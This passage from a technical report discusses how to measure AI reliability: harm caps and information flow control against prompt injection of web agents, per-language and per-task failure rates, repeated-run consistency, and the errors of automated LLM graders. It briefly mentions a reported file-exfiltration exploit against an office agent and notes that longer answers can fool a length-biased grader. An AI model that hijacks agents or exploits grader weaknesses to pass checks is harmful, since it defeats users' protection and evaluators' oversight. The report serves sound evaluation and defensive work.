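The company could instead accept that some attacks will succeed and limit the harm. Suppose ordinary software limits the web agent to spending \$200 a day for each user. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent then can't cost that user more than this, regardless of what the attacker writes or how many times they try. This is a worst-case requirement, like those that Bloomfield and Rushby's guards enforce. But if one malicious page deceives the agents of 10,000 users, the total loss could reach \$2 million in a day, so the company would also need a cap across all its users.

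A limit on *expected* damage would again depend on the distribution of attacks, because it weights each loss by how often attackers cause it. Judgements of severity can also depend on which scenarios testers include. In September, Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. This is reassuring about those scenarios but does not put an upper limit on the harm in others.

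Design can also make some attacks ineffective. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, a system that uses *information flow control* to prevent prompt injection deterministically. Information flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts what a program may do with each kind. For instance, the web agent could read an unfamiliar page, while separate software stops anything on that page from triggering a message that contains the user's passport number. The rule applies to every input, so repeating an attack does not make it more likely to succeed.

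Such a guarantee covers only the actions that the rules restrict, and only if engineers write and implement the rules correctly. VentureBeat reports that days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, researchers at PromptArmor found a way to steal users' confidential files despite the product's restrictions. As with other guards, a limit on how much legitimate work the rules block still holds only relative to a particular distribution of tasks.

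Neither approach helps much when the harmful output is text. If a user persuades a model to explain how to make a weapon, there is no payment to cap, and the answer goes to the person who asked for it. A filter can check the answer first, but attackers can search for its mistakes too. For such failures, developers still have to rely on limits specified for particular attackers and a stated amount of effort.

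## Comparisons across languages, tasks and repeated runs

The same model can fail at very different rates for users who are not trying to make it fail, because they write in different languages and need different kinds of help. A single average hides these differences and shifts when the mix of users changes.

### How the mix changes an average

If slice $s$ makes up a share $w_s$ of the demands, and the system succeeds on a fraction $\theta_s$ of them, its overall success rate is

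$$p = \sum_s w_s\,\theta_s.$$

With two slices, moving a share $\Delta w$ of the demands from one to the other changes $p$ by $\Delta w$ times the gap between their scores. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 55.2% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions at high-school level. These scores come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Going from a mix with 90% BoolQ questions to one with 10% therefore lowers the model's overall score by about 29 points.

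Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0% on the same sets, so the same change would lower its accuracy by less than 5 points. GPT-4o has the higher overall accuracy only if more than 97% of the questions resemble BoolQ. If a requirement limited wrong answers to 15%, GPT-4o would meet it when at least 83% of the questions resembled BoolQ, and Sonnet 4.5 when at least 17% did. A developer could publish ranges like these with its scores so that buyers could check their own mix of questions against them.

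Published averages often use whatever mix the test sets have. In their main evaluation, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weighted each set by its size, which gave 85.1% of the weight to two reading sets and 14.9% to two programming sets. Sonnet 4.5's scores average about 81% with these weights, but swapping the weights to represent a user who mostly programs lowers the average to about 54%. The researchers describe the size-based mix as a stand-in unsuitable for real deployments.

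### Estimating related slices together

The HIP-LLM method estimates success rates for individual slices and for the whole model. It sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. It assumes that a model's success rates are related within a domain, because the tasks need similar skills, but independent across domains.

Within a domain, the subdomains' success rates come from a shared distribution with mean $\mu$ and strength $\nu$. If the model succeeds on $C$ of $N$ tests in a subdomain, the estimate for given values of $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

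$$\hat\theta = \frac{C+\mu\nu}{N+\nu}.$$

This treats the rest of the domain as $\nu$ extra tests with a success rate of $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is 80% and $\nu$ is 50. A subdomain with 45 successes in 50 tests then gets an estimate of 85% instead of the observed 90%, while one with 4,500 successes in 5,000 tests gets 89.9%. Related results therefore affect the estimate much less when the subdomain has many tests of its own.

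The method estimates $\mu$ and $\nu$ from the test results, starting from the assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor gives ranges instead of exact values. For example, the assessor might say that the success rate in reasoning is probably between 80% and 90%, and give this belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. Software repeats the calculation for many priors within those ranges and reports the highest and lowest results. If these results are far apart, the conclusion depends on the prior.

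HIP-LLM then combines the estimates using the usage weights. In principle, an assessor who is unsure of the mix can enter a probability distribution for the weights. But the paper's theorems and experiments use fixed weights, so the published ranges do not include uncertainty about the mix. To study the effect of the mix, the researchers repeated the calculation with RACE-H making up 10%, 51.7% and 90% of the reading questions. GPT-4o's results for the three mixes were well separated, while Sonnet 4.5's overlapped strongly.

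If a company knew only that the BoolQ share was between 10% and 90%, it could conclude that GPT-4o's accuracy was between 59% and 87%. The company could narrow this range with records of what its users ask, but more test questions would help little.

The researchers also tested HIP-LLM and three other methods on simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6%. With small samples, using the true mix made the estimates more accurate. With large samples, all four methods were more accurate with a mix based on dataset sizes than with the true one. The errors were all under 2 percentage points, so the simulation is a weak test of how much the mix matters. HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, which excludes agents that carry memory between tasks.

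### Differences between languages

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, across 18 languages. Each model acted as a moderator and decided whether a prompt or a response was unsafe. Companies use language models to filter content in this way, so a wrong decision would be a failure of a moderation service. The comparison did not measure how often the models themselves gave harmful replies in each language.

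The score is $F_1$, which combines two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of unsafe texts the model catches, $FP$ the number of safe texts it wrongly flags, and $FN$ the number of unsafe texts it misses. A perfect model scores 1.

One benchmark, PolyGuardPrompt, covers general kinds of harm in 17 languages, and each model's scores differed little between languages. When judging prompts, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language, and the widest gap for any model was 0.09, between Doubao 1.8's scores in English and Thai. Four of the five models did best in English.

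The gaps were wider on ML-Bench, a private benchmark in 13 languages based on the AI regulations and safety guidelines of countries associated with each language. These are the results for judging prompts:

| Model | Reported average | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.91 (Arabic, Portuguese) | 0.74 (Japanese) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.75 (Chinese) | 0.61 (Japanese) |
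| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.54 | 0.65 (Arabic) | 0.40 (Hindi) |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.53 | 0.64 (Chinese) | 0.42 (Japanese, Korean) |
| Doubao 1.8 | 0.33 | 0.45 (Chinese) | 0.20 (Hindi) |

Ma and colleagues attribute these gaps to some languages having much less training text than others. The scores only partly fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro did no better in French than in Hindi, and Japanese has plenty of written text. The ML-Bench questions also cover different rules in different languages, so a low score in Japanese could mean that the Japanese rules are harder to apply, not that the model understands Japanese less well.

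A model's weakest language can also depend on the task. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 on Arabic prompts, its joint best result on that test, but 0.55 when it judged responses in Arabic, its joint worst. Separate limits for each language would not reveal this difference unless they were also set separately for each task.

The researchers also combine all four tests into one multilingual safety score for each model. Doubao 1.8 scores 51.75%, although its results range from 0.87 for English prompts on PolyGuardPrompt to 0.11 for Arabic responses on ML-Bench. Even a single $F_1$ score does not determine a failure rate. A moderator with a score of 0.8 may miss a third of unsafe texts and never raise a false alarm, or catch every unsafe text while a third of its flags are wrong. Applying a limit on missed texts would require the underlying counts.

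Because the study tested each model only once, it cannot show whether the gaps are closing. The 18 languages also leave out several widely spoken ones, such as Bengali, Urdu and Swahili.

### How translation can create or hide a gap

The simplest way to compare languages is to translate the same questions into each one, but translation errors can distort the comparison. Suppose a model fails on 5% of questions in both English and Hindi. If translators change the meaning of 4% of the Hindi questions, so that the answer key no longer fits and the model loses nearly all of them, its measured failure rate in Hindi will be

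$$0.96 \times 5\% + 0.04 \times 100\% = 8.8\%.$$

The test would show a gap of almost 4 points that does not exist.

Errors in translating harmful requests can instead hide a real gap between languages. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests in English and 10% in Hindi. If half of the Hindi requests lose their harmful meaning in translation, the model will answer those harmlessly and its measured rate in Hindi will also be 5%.

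Fluent speakers can check the translations, but even accurate ones may not resemble what people type. Hindi speakers, for example, may write in Latin letters or switch to English halfway through a sentence. Testers can instead ask local speakers to write questions from scratch. This brings the test closer to real use but makes the languages harder to compare, because the questions then differ in difficulty as well as language. Testers need matched questions to study whether a model treats languages equally, but if they are checking a requirement for a Hindi service, they need questions that represent its users.

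### A weak category behind a good average

Ma and colleagues also tested the models' own replies on five safety benchmarks, four in English and one in Chinese. Qwen3-VL averaged 80.19%, so it would have met an 80% requirement. It scored between 77% and 97% on four of the benchmarks but only 45% on BBQ, which tests for social bias.

BBQ is a multiple-choice test. In one question, a teenager and "an old geezer" take part in an interview about people who struggle with technology, and the model has to pick which of them is out of touch. The text doesn't specify, so the correct answer is "unknown", but Qwen3-VL chose the older person. A model can be very good at refusing dangerous requests and still make this kind of mistake, because refusing doesn't help it answer the question correctly.

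The researchers used an open-source Qwen model to remove easy questions from three of the benchmarks, including BBQ, and then drew 100 of the remaining questions from each. Qwen3-VL's 45% score is therefore not an estimate of how often it shows bias in ordinary use. If Qwen3-VL shares the filtering model's weaknesses, the filter also made the test harder for it than for its competitors.

The choice of average also affects the ranking. The published figure gives each benchmark equal weight, which puts Doubao 1.8 ahead of Qwen3-VL, by 82.09% to 80.19%. Weighting each test prompt equally would put Qwen3-VL ahead, by about 87% to 83%, because it does best on the two largest benchmarks. Neither set of weights is based on how people actually use the models.

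The same pattern appears in tests of whether the models follow rules derived from the EU's AI Act, a NIST framework and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. GPT-5.2 complied in 90.22% of cases on average but in only 66.67% of those about transparency. Qwen3-VL averaged 77.11%, with 100% on ethics and 48.60% on identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits.

### Repeated runs of the same task

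Differences between slices would remain even if a model always gave the same answer to the same question, but agents also vary from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

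Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds in a share $q$ of its runs on a task, that task's score is

$$1-4q(1-q).$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and close to 0 if the agent succeeds about half the time. The agent's *outcome consistency* is the average of these scores over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed in 60% of attempts can differ widely in consistency. If one solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time, its consistency is 1. If the other solves each task in three of five attempts, its consistency is 0.04.

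The two agents have the same average failure rate but need different precautions. If the consistent agent's failures share a recognisable feature, a company can exclude those tasks from its ODD. Excluding tasks would not help with the other agent, because it can fail on any task. Retrying might help, provided there is a way to recognise a correct result and a failed attempt does no harm. If its runs are independent, this agent has a 99% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

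Consistency is not entirely separate from accuracy. An agent that improved from 60% to 90% on every task would see its consistency rise from 0.04 to 0.64 if the measured shares matched those rates. Five runs also make an erratic agent look steadier than it is. If an agent's true success rate on a task is $p$, the expected score for $K$ runs is

$$1-4p(1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right),$$

so an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.2 on average, not 0.

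Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They had turned off random word choice where the developer allowed it, so outcomes could vary more in ordinary use. When they made some of the agents' tools fail, most agents coped well, but many were sensitive to rephrased instructions.

Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness to such changes, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but this score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The finding covers only these two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and a different program might produce different results. It does show that a higher pass rate is not enough evidence that an agent will repeat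 its successes.

The researchers keep safety out of the average because a rare disaster would barely change it. They use a language model to find broken rules and rate their severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

$$1-\Pr(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}].$$

An agent that breaks a rule with the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 on safety. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, these violations would lower the overall score by only 0.0025, and a 0.01 increase in consistency would offset that.

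But the safety score is itself an average, so an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Separate limits for each level of severity would distinguish the two agents, and Zhao accepts that different consequences can justify separate categories. But separate limits would also require far more tasks. Even if an agent broke no rules on τ-bench's 26 tasks, and those tasks were a random sample of its work, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it breaks rules in less than about 11% of tasks.

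### A limit for every slice

One remedy for misleading averages is to set a separate limit on the failure rate for each combination of language and task. With 50 languages and 20 kinds of task, there are 1,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 failure-free tests for each combination, or 299,000 in total. A developer can easily run that many prompts, but grading the answers by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 10,000 hours and require people who between them read all 50 languages. Automated graders may be weaker in some of those languages.

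Many good cells would also fail by chance. If the true failure rate is 0.1% everywhere, a tenth of the limit, each cell has a 74% chance of passing, and about 260 of the 1,000 would fail. For a 95% chance that every cell passes, the system would need a failure rate of about one in 6 million. Allowing up to two failures in 628 tests per cell would reduce the number of good cells that fail to about 26, but would raise the total to 628,000 tests.

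Bad cells can pass by chance too, and how much this matters depends on how the company uses the results. If it releases the model only when all 1,000 cells pass, 299 tests per cell are enough. A model with even one bad cell has at most a 5% chance of release, because that cell would have to pass. If the company instead approves each cell that passes, it will approve about 5 of every 100 cells whose failure rates are just above the limit. To keep the chance of approving any bad cell below 5%, it would need 986 failure-free tests per cell, nearly a million in total.

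The lowest score in a large table also tends to understate the model's true success rate in that cell. If a model succeeds 90% of the time in all 1,000 cells and testers run 100 tests in each, the lowest measured score will be around 80%. Publishing only the best of ten results overstates performance for the same reason. Testers should retest a low-scoring cell on new questions before concluding that the model is weak there.

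### Weighting by harm and pooling results

A company could instead limit the total expected harm. If $f_s$ is the failure rate in slice $s$ and $h_s$ is the average harm from a failure there, the requirement is

$$\sum_s w_s\,h_s\,f_s \le H,$$

where $H$ is the harm the company will tolerate per demand. Suppose 99% of questions are about bills and 1% are about medicine doses, and a wrong dose is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong bill. With failure rates of 2% for bills and 0.5% for doses, the questions about doses cause more than 70% of the expected harm. The company should therefore test them far more often than users ask them. It also has to defend the figure of 1,000, which may be difficult.

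Harm weighting does little to protect small groups. If speakers of one language send 0.1% of the requests and the model fails on half of them, this adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A small improvement in English could offset that increase. If the company wants to guarantee those users a minimum standard, it needs a separate limit for their language.

Pooling, as in HIP-LLM, reduces the number of tests needed by using results from related slices. A pooled model could describe 1,000 combinations of language and task with about 70 numbers, one for each language and one for each kind of task. This assumes that the difficulty of a combination can be roughly predicted from the difficulty of its language and of its task. GPT-5.2's results in Arabic show how this assumption can fail, since they were among its best for prompts and among its worst for responses.

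Pooling can also hide the weak slice that testers are looking for. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 45 of 100 questions on bias and averaged 89% on the other four safety benchmarks. If a pooled estimate gave those four benchmarks a combined weight of 100 questions, it would put the model's accuracy on bias at 67%. HIP-LLM estimates how strongly to pool from how much the slices differ, so it should pool less when the differences are this large. But that estimate requires enough data in each slice, and testers have the most reason to pool when data are scarce.

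Testers could combine these methods by using a pooled estimate to find cells that are probably weak, running more tests there, and reserving separate limits for the cells where failure would do the most harm or where a group of users would otherwise have no protection. A narrow service also has far fewer cells. A billing assistant that handles five kinds of question in two languages has only ten, so meeting a 1% limit in each would take 2,990 failure-free tests in total.

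## Studies of automated graders

Testers can count only what the grader marks as a failure. SMIRK's testers could check its output against labelled boxes, but a question about chest pain has many acceptable answers, and two doctors may disagree about which ones are acceptable. Grading such answers takes judgement, and developers with thousands to grade often use another model to grade most of them.

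### What different graders can check

The simplest grader checks for an *exact match* between the output and a stored answer. This works for multiple-choice questions and most arithmetic, although it may reject "one thousand" when the stored answer is "1,000". Testers can grade code with *unit tests*, small programs that check what the code does, but the audits of SWE-bench found that these can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones.

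A language model can grade open-ended answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. Evaluators can also use a panel of models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), for example, counts a response as unsafe when at least two of three safety models flag it. If each model wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers and their mistakes are independent, the panel will wrongly flag about 0.12% of acceptable answers, but the rate stays at 2% if all three models make the same mistakes.

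Zhao points out that agreement within a panel of graders cannot reveal a bias they all share. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. Researchers therefore usually check model graders against human experts, who are slower and more expensive and do not always agree with each other.

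### False alarms and missed failures

Two numbers describe a pass-or-fail grader. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* $c$ is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the observed rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = ps + (1-p)(1-c).$$

Suppose a model fails on 1% of 100,000 demands, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The grader catches 900 of the 1,000 failures but also flags 1,980 of the 99,000 acceptable answers. The observed failure rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about 69% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

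Testers who know the grader's error rates can correct for them:

$$\hat p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. In the example, it gives $0.0088/0.88 = 1\%$, the true rate. If the testers assumed a specificity of 97% instead, they would get $-0.0012/0.87$, or about −0.14%. A negative rate is impossible, so they would know something was wrong. If they assumed 98.5%, they would get 1.6%, which is wrong but looks plausible.

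Human checks rarely determine specificity to within a percentage point. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether reviewers of scientific papers had made similar points, and applied the same correction. The model was right about 91 of the 94 pairs that people considered different, a specificity of 96.8%. With so few pairs, the true value could be from about 91% to 99%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

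The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the model that scored them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all the notes about orders and confirmations under brand voice. The gate did not use the model's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A more accurate model would not have changed the gate's results until engineers connected its scores to the gate.

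### How accurate a grader must be

A tester who knows only the grader's sensitivity $s$ can still put a cautious upper limit on the true failure rate. False alarms can only raise the observed rate $p_{\text{obs}}$, so the true rate is at most $p_{\text{obs}}/s$. Supporting a 1% limit at 95% confidence requires 332 answers with none flagged if the grader catches 90% of failures, compared with 299 if the grader is perfect.

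Low specificity makes such a test almost impossible to pass. With a specificity of 98%, even a model that never failed would give 332 answers without being flagged only about once in 800 attempts. A grader used this way needs a false-alarm rate well below the limit.

Correction relaxes this condition, but somebody then has to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. To determine a specificity near 98% to within 0.1 points, people would have to grade about 75,000 acceptable answers. Lee and colleagues derive when the correction is worthwhile, assuming unlimited machine grades. For rare failures, their condition simplifies to approximately

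$$1-c < s(2s-1)\,p.$$

If this condition does not hold, the human grades alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected machine grades. With a sensitivity of 90%, the false-alarm rate must be less than about 72% of the failure rate. Specificity must therefore be at least 99.3% when 1% of answers fail and 99.93% when 0.1% fail. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none met the condition, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

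*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same error model to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. The method converts the limit into a maximum share of flagged answers, then lowers that maximum to allow for uncertainty about the grader. For the grader above, a 2% limit becomes a maximum of 3.76%. If people grade 1,000 answers and find 10 failures, the allowance lowers the maximum to about 2.97%. The example model, with 2.88% flagged, would barely pass. The 1,000 human grades alone give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate, so they support the claim that it is below 2% more clearly than the method that adds 100,000 machine grades.

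Feng and colleagues' method works better when graders are accurate and failures are more common. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may become unreliable when failures are rare.

### Comparisons with people on safety

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) compared model graders with trained annotators at Microsoft. The annotators labelled 1,250 prompts and their responses for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, which gave 5,000 decisions about responses. They judged the response harmful in 146 of these (2.9%). GPT-5 flagged 303, and the annotators agreed with 70 of those flags. It did much better on the prompts, where the annotators agreed with 82% of its flags and it caught 92% of the content they had judged harmful.

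Responses are harder to grade partly because a safe response may discuss the same dangerous subject as the request. Nearly half of GPT-5's errors in grading responses involved educational or explanatory text, and many involved alarming words in a harmless context.

Other studies found errors in both directions. The grader in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that respond to speech, erred mostly by flagging safe responses because of their topic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by missing harmful responses. Some counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

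| Grader and sample | Harmful, according to people | Harmful, according to the grader | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 5,000 decisions | 2.9% | 6.1% | 233 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, same decisions | 2.9% | 2.4% | 74 | 99 |
| Grader for speech models, 500 responses | 37.2% | 45.2% | 43 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 200 responses | 56% | 50% | 1 | 13 |

With a limit of 4%, GPT-5 would fail a set of responses that DeepSeek and the human annotators would pass. DeepSeek's total is close to the human annotators' total only because its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. It missed two-thirds of the harmful content, so its total could be badly wrong on a set with a different share of harmful responses. Hu and colleagues' annotators wrote the prompts to cover a range of severity, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

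When failures are rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a grader can detect them. GPT-5 chose the annotators' severity level in 93.4% of decisions, but a grader that called every response safe would have matched them in 97.1%. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tests a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, avoids this problem by reporting agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met.

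*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes its measured rates of harmful responses as mild underestimates, but the error may be larger. The researchers checked 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had labeled safe, and the published totals imply that 13 were harmful. If those 100 were a random sample, a measured rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 22%.

Even without human labels, comparing two graders can show that a result depends on which one is used. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), two graders assessed the same 400 responses and agreed on 90% of them. One flagged 62 responses (15.5%) and the other 49 (12.3%), with 36 in common, so the result would have exceeded a 14% limit with the first grader but met it with the second.

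### Comparisons on open-ended tasks

Medical evaluators have checked model graders especially often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that reported how often model graders agreed with experts. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Specific criteria seem to help automated graders agree with physicians. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), scores from a grader with a detailed rubric correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary model grader. HealthBench, a set of health conversations, uses criteria that physicians wrote. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' on 60,896 examples, and the model agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes.

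Models can also grade an agent's narrower subtasks well. For *HealthAdminBench* (2026), four people reviewed 60 subtasks from an agent's administrative work. They agreed with GPT-5.4's grades in 93.3% of cases, and with each other at the same rate. That is good enough to tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one, but it would not support a 1% limit on failures, because the reviewers and the model disagreed in 6.7% of cases.

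People's preferences between two answers are harder to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 chatbot comparisons and matched the human choice in 68% of them. Lee and colleagues found that model rankings based on raw machine grades could differ from those based on human votes, and that correcting the grades improved the rankings in those cases.

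### Long answers, familiar answers and other languages

Zhao's list of known biases in model graders includes preferences for long answers and for their own outputs. Suppose a grader that rewards length catches 90% of failures in short answers but only 60% in long ones, with a specificity of 98% for both. A model that fails 5% of the time would have an observed failure rate of 6.4% with short answers and 4.9% with long ones. Its developer could meet a 5% limit just by making the answers longer.

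If a grader favors its own outputs, its error rates depend on which model it is grading. Suppose two models each fail 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of failures in both. It passes 98% of acceptable answers from its own model and 95% from the other. The observed failure rates are 6.4% and 9.3%. If testers measure the grader's errors only on its own model and use them to correct both rates, they will estimate a failure rate of 5% for the grader's own model and 8.2% for the other.

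A grader's error rates can differ between models for other reasons too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the correction on two models' answers to biology questions, using the same grader for both. The quantity $s+c-1$ is 0 for a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and 1 for a perfect grader. It was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. The correction divides by this quantity, so at 0.09 an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the corrected rate. When Fiedler applied one model's correction to both, the wrong model came out ahead with high confidence. Testers who compare models therefore need human grades for each one, at least until they have shown that the grader's error rates are similar across the models.

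*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six graders reached the same verdict in English and five other languages. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers, and Google Translate translated them. On regulated subjects such as financial advice, Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched across languages 80% of the time. Haiku rated most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same safety verdict. It was grading its own answers, but other graders were almost as uniform, so the result does not show that it favors its own work.

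The graders were generally more consistent on violence and other obvious harms. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they measured consistency, not accuracy. Some of the differences may also come from the translations.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared an automated grader, GPT-5.4-mini, with trained annotators in two languages. The grader disagreed with the annotators on 3.9% of 1,932 decisions in English and 5.3% of the same number in Chinese. The gap is small, but Chinese has far more written text than most languages, so the result is weak evidence of a grader's accuracy in Telugu or Farsi.

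### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human-graded sample to correct the average of a large machine-graded one. Let $\bar m_N$ be the share of $N$ answers that the machine flags. On a separate sample of $n$ answers, let $\bar h_n$ be the share that people mark as failures and $\bar m_n$ the share that the machine flags. The estimate is

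$$\hat p = \bar m_N + (\bar h_n - \bar m_n).$$

Suppose the machine flags 2,880 of 100,000 answers. People find 10 failures in another 1,000. The machine catches nine of those and wrongly flags 20 acceptable answers, 29 flags in all. The estimate is $2.88\% + (1.0\% - 2.9\%) = 0.98\%$. Its margin of error at 95% confidence is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-m)}{n}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}.$$

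The interval therefore runs from about 0.1% to 1.9%. The 1,000 human grades alone give an estimate of 1.0% with a margin of 0.6 points. Adding the machine grades made the estimate less precise because the number of grader mistakes (21) varies more from sample to sample than the number of failures (10).

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the machine's contribution by a weight chosen to reduce the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.31, and the margin falls to 0.53 points. The 100,000 machine grades then narrow the margin as much as about 370 extra human grades would. If the machine's specificity were 99.9%, even the simple version would have a margin of about 0.3 points, half that of the human grades alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared PPI++ with the Rogan–Gladen correction and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient.

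The human-graded sample must resemble the machine-graded one. If testers picked 1,000 answers so that half were failures, the grader would flag 46% of the 1,000, and the formula would estimate the failure rate at 6.9% instead of 1%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not, since failures chosen for study may be easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones.

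Testers may also want to use earlier results to choose which answers humans review next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although newer versions relax this assumption.

Rare failures remain difficult to sample. If 0.1% of answers fail, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case it provides no evidence about the grader's sensitivity. Human reviewers could instead check every answer the grader flags. In the example, that would remove all the false alarms and leave 900 confirmed failures. But the 97,120 unflagged answers would still contain 100 failures, about one in 970, which reviewers could find only by reading a large sample of those answers.

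### When the human graders disagree

All these corrections treat the human grade as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the grade or have a rule for settling disagreements, and Feng and colleagues describe subjective tasks as an open problem.

The rule for combining reviewers' judgments can affect the failure rate more than sampling error does. Suppose three doctors review 1,000 answers. All three object to 10 answers, exactly two object to another 10, and only one objects to another 40. The failure rate is 1% if all three must object, 2% if a majority must, and 6% if one objection is enough. More machine grades would narrow the interval around whichever rate the testers used, but would not help them decide which rule to apply.

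Measured agreement depends on the rule for counting it too. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a model grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreement also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared graders with two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a GPT-5.1 grader scored 0.78 against the first group, mostly resident physicians, and 0.74 against the second, more senior group.

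A model grader can therefore match human performance and still be a weak basis for a limit. In *MedHELM* (2025), a panel of models had an agreement score of 0.47 with clinicians, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians. This supports using the panel in place of one more clinician. But if clinicians agree this little about what makes an answer good, grades from either the panel or another clinician can't establish with much certainty whether 1% or 3% of answers fail.

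A requirement can reduce this problem by naming the reviewers, the rubric and the rule for settling disputes, or by covering only failures that people can identify reliably. For example, reviewers can check the amount in a billing answer against the customer's account, but a requirement about "unhelpful" answers may need several reviewers and a looser limit.

### Noisy labels in perception

People also make mistakes when they label images. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) relabelled 1,000 images from nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, because earlier papers had reported errors in its labels. They also needed rules about what to count, such as ignoring pedestrians on the pavement and including a traffic light only if the annotators could tell its colour. Two people each labelled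 half the images and checked the other's work. They then agreed completely, but their agreement was not independent because each had seen the other's labels.

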